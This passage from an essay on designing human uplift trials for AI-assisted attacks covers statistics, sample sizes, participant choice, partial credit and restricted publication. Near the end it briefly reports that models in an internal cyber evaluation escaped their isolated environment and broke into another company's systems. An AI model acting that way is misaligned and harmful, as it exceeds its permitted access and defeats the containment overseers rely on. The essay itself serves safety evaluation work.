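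A ratio also doesn't show how low the starting rate was, and it becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the system has made something newly possible. Small trials could easily produce an infinite ratio by chance. If 10% of people could succeed without AI, a control group of ten would contain no successes about 35% of the time.

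The proposal responds to gaps in existing evaluations. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, of which four gave no sample size and only one released its data. They also ask researchers to study why AI helps people, including whether it supplies missing information or speeds up work people could do anyway. Their three conditions don't separate these explanations, so testing for reallocation would still require the groups with fixed hours.

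Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, takes a less mathematical approach. It recommends measuring the "distance to harm", meaning how far a particular actor still is from a specified harmful outcome. Musheno compares the outcome to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder whose rungs are money, expertise, equipment and access. AI can add some of the missing rungs.

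Musheno asks evaluators to report the outcome, the actor's existing resources and the bottleneck that the model weakens. Musheno also asks for any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human work and physical limits that remain; and whether the same ability helps defenders. Such a report comes closer to measuring a campaign than a list of stage scores does. For instance, a model's explanation of a process would not count as supplying equipment that the actor doesn't have.

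An actor can use time saved by the AI to improve work that the AI never touches. The ladder image doesn't show this, because each rung adds only its own height. Evaluators could measure this reallocation by recording the total hours available and how the actor divides them, with and without the model.

### Choosing the actor and the comparison

Trials of novices can't replace trials of skilled people. In the four-stage example, competent people who are short of time gain the most, but they may not be the ones who save the most time. In a survey of workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that less experienced workers saved more time with AI, and that a 20-year difference in experience was associated with a gap of 1.92 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to measure hours saved and the resulting success separately at each skill level.

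Researchers also need clear rules about who belongs to each level. Gupta and colleagues set minimum and maximum training requirements for their participants. They invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants or teams. Real attackers won't volunteer, so researchers have to recruit students or professionals, whose motives differ from those of attackers.

Experience with AI matters too. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete beginner would get little from an AI system but might succeed after six months of learning about such tools. A trial that gives people no practice may therefore underestimate what they could do a year after a model's release.

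*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that a comparison group meant to work without AI may still use it, because search engines increasingly contain AI and participants may use chatbots after hours. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about several remedies, including restricted laptops and a post-trial amnesty for participants who admit breaking the rules.

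Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can also hide cumulative gains. If five successive models each raise success by 30%, each gain looks modest, but together they multiply success by about 3.7. Researchers could use two comparison groups, one with the usual current tools and one with the same older tools in every trial.

Defenders also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues asked security specialists to estimate, for each part of a plan, how likely the authorities were to stop the attacker. Such estimates are safe and inexpensive to collect, but nobody can check them against an outcome. Using live defenders on a cyber range would be more realistic, but results would vary more, so the trial would need more participants. Without live defenders, a trial can't show whether attackers' extra time makes detection more or less likely.

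Defenders can also reallocate saved time. *Constraint Migration* concludes that evaluations should compare attackers' and defenders' gains in total output, not their speeds at individual stages. A fuller trial would therefore give AI to both sides in some runs and to only one side in others.

### Choosing the finish line

The main outcome should be whether participants complete the final goal, but this measure is uninformative when almost nobody does. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that scoring smaller tasks can preserve useful information in that case. For a campaign, partial credit is better based on the furthest point reached towards the goal than on the number of steps or findings, because repeated early successes can't raise it. Researchers should choose the rule for partial credit before they see any results, and report completion rates alongside the partial scores.

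Cut-offs need the same care. Gupta and colleagues counted a gain only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale, which for a probability means ten percentage points. Under that rule, a rise from 40% to 50% could pass, but a rise from 6.25% to 14.8% would fail even though it more than doubles the chance of success.

A trial with one fixed target also misses two uses of saved time. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines "volume uplift" as an increase in the number of attacks and "target uplift" as a move to larger and possibly better-defended victims. An attacker who moves to harder targets could keep the same success rate and still do more damage. To measure all three uses, researchers could give each participant a single time budget for several simulated networks of increasing difficulty, then record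 which ones the participant attempts and completes.

Participants also need a reason to use the time they save. Yu and colleagues paid each tester a flat 1,000 yuan, and Tang and colleagues paid $10 for taking part. People paid a flat fee may relax once the easy work is done. A bonus for reaching the final goal would better match an attacker's motivation, though Paskov and colleagues warn that strong incentives can tempt the control group to cheat.

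Each attempt should end when the person reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of time, and researchers should record which of these happened. They also need a rule for ending the whole trial. If there is no real effect, but they check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a test is significant at the 5% level, they will get a false alarm about 14% of the time. They can avoid this by planning the interim checks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one.

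### How many people a trial needs

The required sample depends heavily on the size of the effect. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. By that standard, distinguishing a 10% completion rate from a 20% one takes about 199 people per group. In the penetration testing trial, 15% of testers without AI and 65% of testers with it reached the internal network. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 14 people per group.

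Recent proposals would raise these numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field.

| Standard | People per group, 10% against 20% | People per group, 15% against 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% test | 199 | 14 |
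| 95% power, 5% test | 329 | 22 |
| 80% power, 0.5% test | 338 | 24 |
| 95% power, 0.5% test | 502 | 35 |

These figures come from a standard approximation, and the smallest groups would need a few more people for an exact test. High power seems more important for a decision about safeguards than a very strict test, because a company can relax a precaution more easily than it can undo a release.

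The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With two equal groups, a trial of that size would detect a rise from 10% to 20% only about 31% of the time, so a statistically insignificant result would be weak evidence of safety. Researchers would need about 620 people per group to show that two rates near 10% differ by less than five percentage points.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The sample size needed also depends on the baseline rate. With 95% power and a 5% significance level, detecting a rise from 10% to 50% takes about 32 people per group, but detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 470.

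Splitting the gain takes more participants than measuring the total. If real people behaved like the attacker in the four-stage example, a two-group trial would need about 200 people per group to detect the total gain. The four-group trial would need about 320 per group, or nearly 1,300 altogether. *Principles and Guidelines* gives a similar rule of thumb that testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times the sample.

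A smaller version would include only the two groups with AI, one with fixed hours and one with free hours, and would need about 400 people in the example. But it couldn't show whether the fixed schedule makes people do worse even without AI, so researchers would need other evidence that the schedule is harmless.

### Keeping results current

A model can change during a trial. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to one fixed version for the whole study.

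Repeating a large trial for every new model isn't practical. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift crossed a set limit.

The method could capture some of the benefit of saved time, because its predictions would be based on trials that include it. But two models with the same scores would get the same prediction even if one saved people far more hours. Adding a measure of time saved, such as the expert hours a model can reliably replace, might help. Few trial results are available, and predictions for a much stronger model would go beyond the data.

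### Cost, safety and publication

Which of these designs anyone uses will probably depend on cost. At the fee Yu and colleagues paid, 1,300 testers would cost 1.3 million yuan, before any spending on staff, networks or AI. Paskov and colleagues report two ideas for saving money. Researchers could pilot the tasks on AI agents to find faults, though the agents may not behave like people. Companies that introduce a new tool in phases could let researchers compare staff who have it with staff who are still waiting for it. Penetration testing firms could do this in their ordinary, authorised work.

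Ethics limit how realistic a test can be. Gupta and colleagues didn't have anyone carry out the plans in their study, so experts judged whether the plans would work. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless proxy tasks and propose checking how well results on one task predict results on similar ones. They suggest a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation, which still leaves up to 75% unexplained.

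A proxy for a whole campaign also has to divide time among the stages as the real task does. Suppose the stage that AI takes over uses 10% of the hours in the proxy but 25% in the real task, and everything else follows the four-stage example. The proxy would show a 1.37-fold gain when the real gain was 2.37-fold. Researchers can check the division of time with people who know the real work, without asking anyone to do anything harmful.

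Containment matters even when the task is a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Musheno argues that tests should not try to reproduce sensitive real systems perfectly. In a trial with people, researchers also need to be able to stop a run immediately, because most of the assisted testers went outside their permitted area even with a person at the keyboard.

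When researchers find a dangerous ability, they can fix it before publishing. Gupta and colleagues evaluated a model before its release, and Amazon then added safeguards where the results raised concern. In a second test with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

A table of the stages where extra hours raised success would help a company choose safeguards, but publishing it would show attackers where to work harder. Researchers can restrict that table, the task materials and the detailed logs to people with authorised access. A public report can still give the type of participant, the total hours, the comparison tools, the stopping rule and the completion rates with their uncertainty. It can also give the overall direct and reallocation gains, since neither number identifies a stage.

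Companies sometimes withhold much more than this. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that readers of developers' reports often can't tell whether participants were given a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues recommend giving different audiences different levels of detail, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state what their sample was too small to show.

Restricted results are harder for outsiders to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep confidential registers where researchers file their plans before collecting data, and that independent experts review the methods. Those experts could later check the hours recorded for each stage against the published totals.
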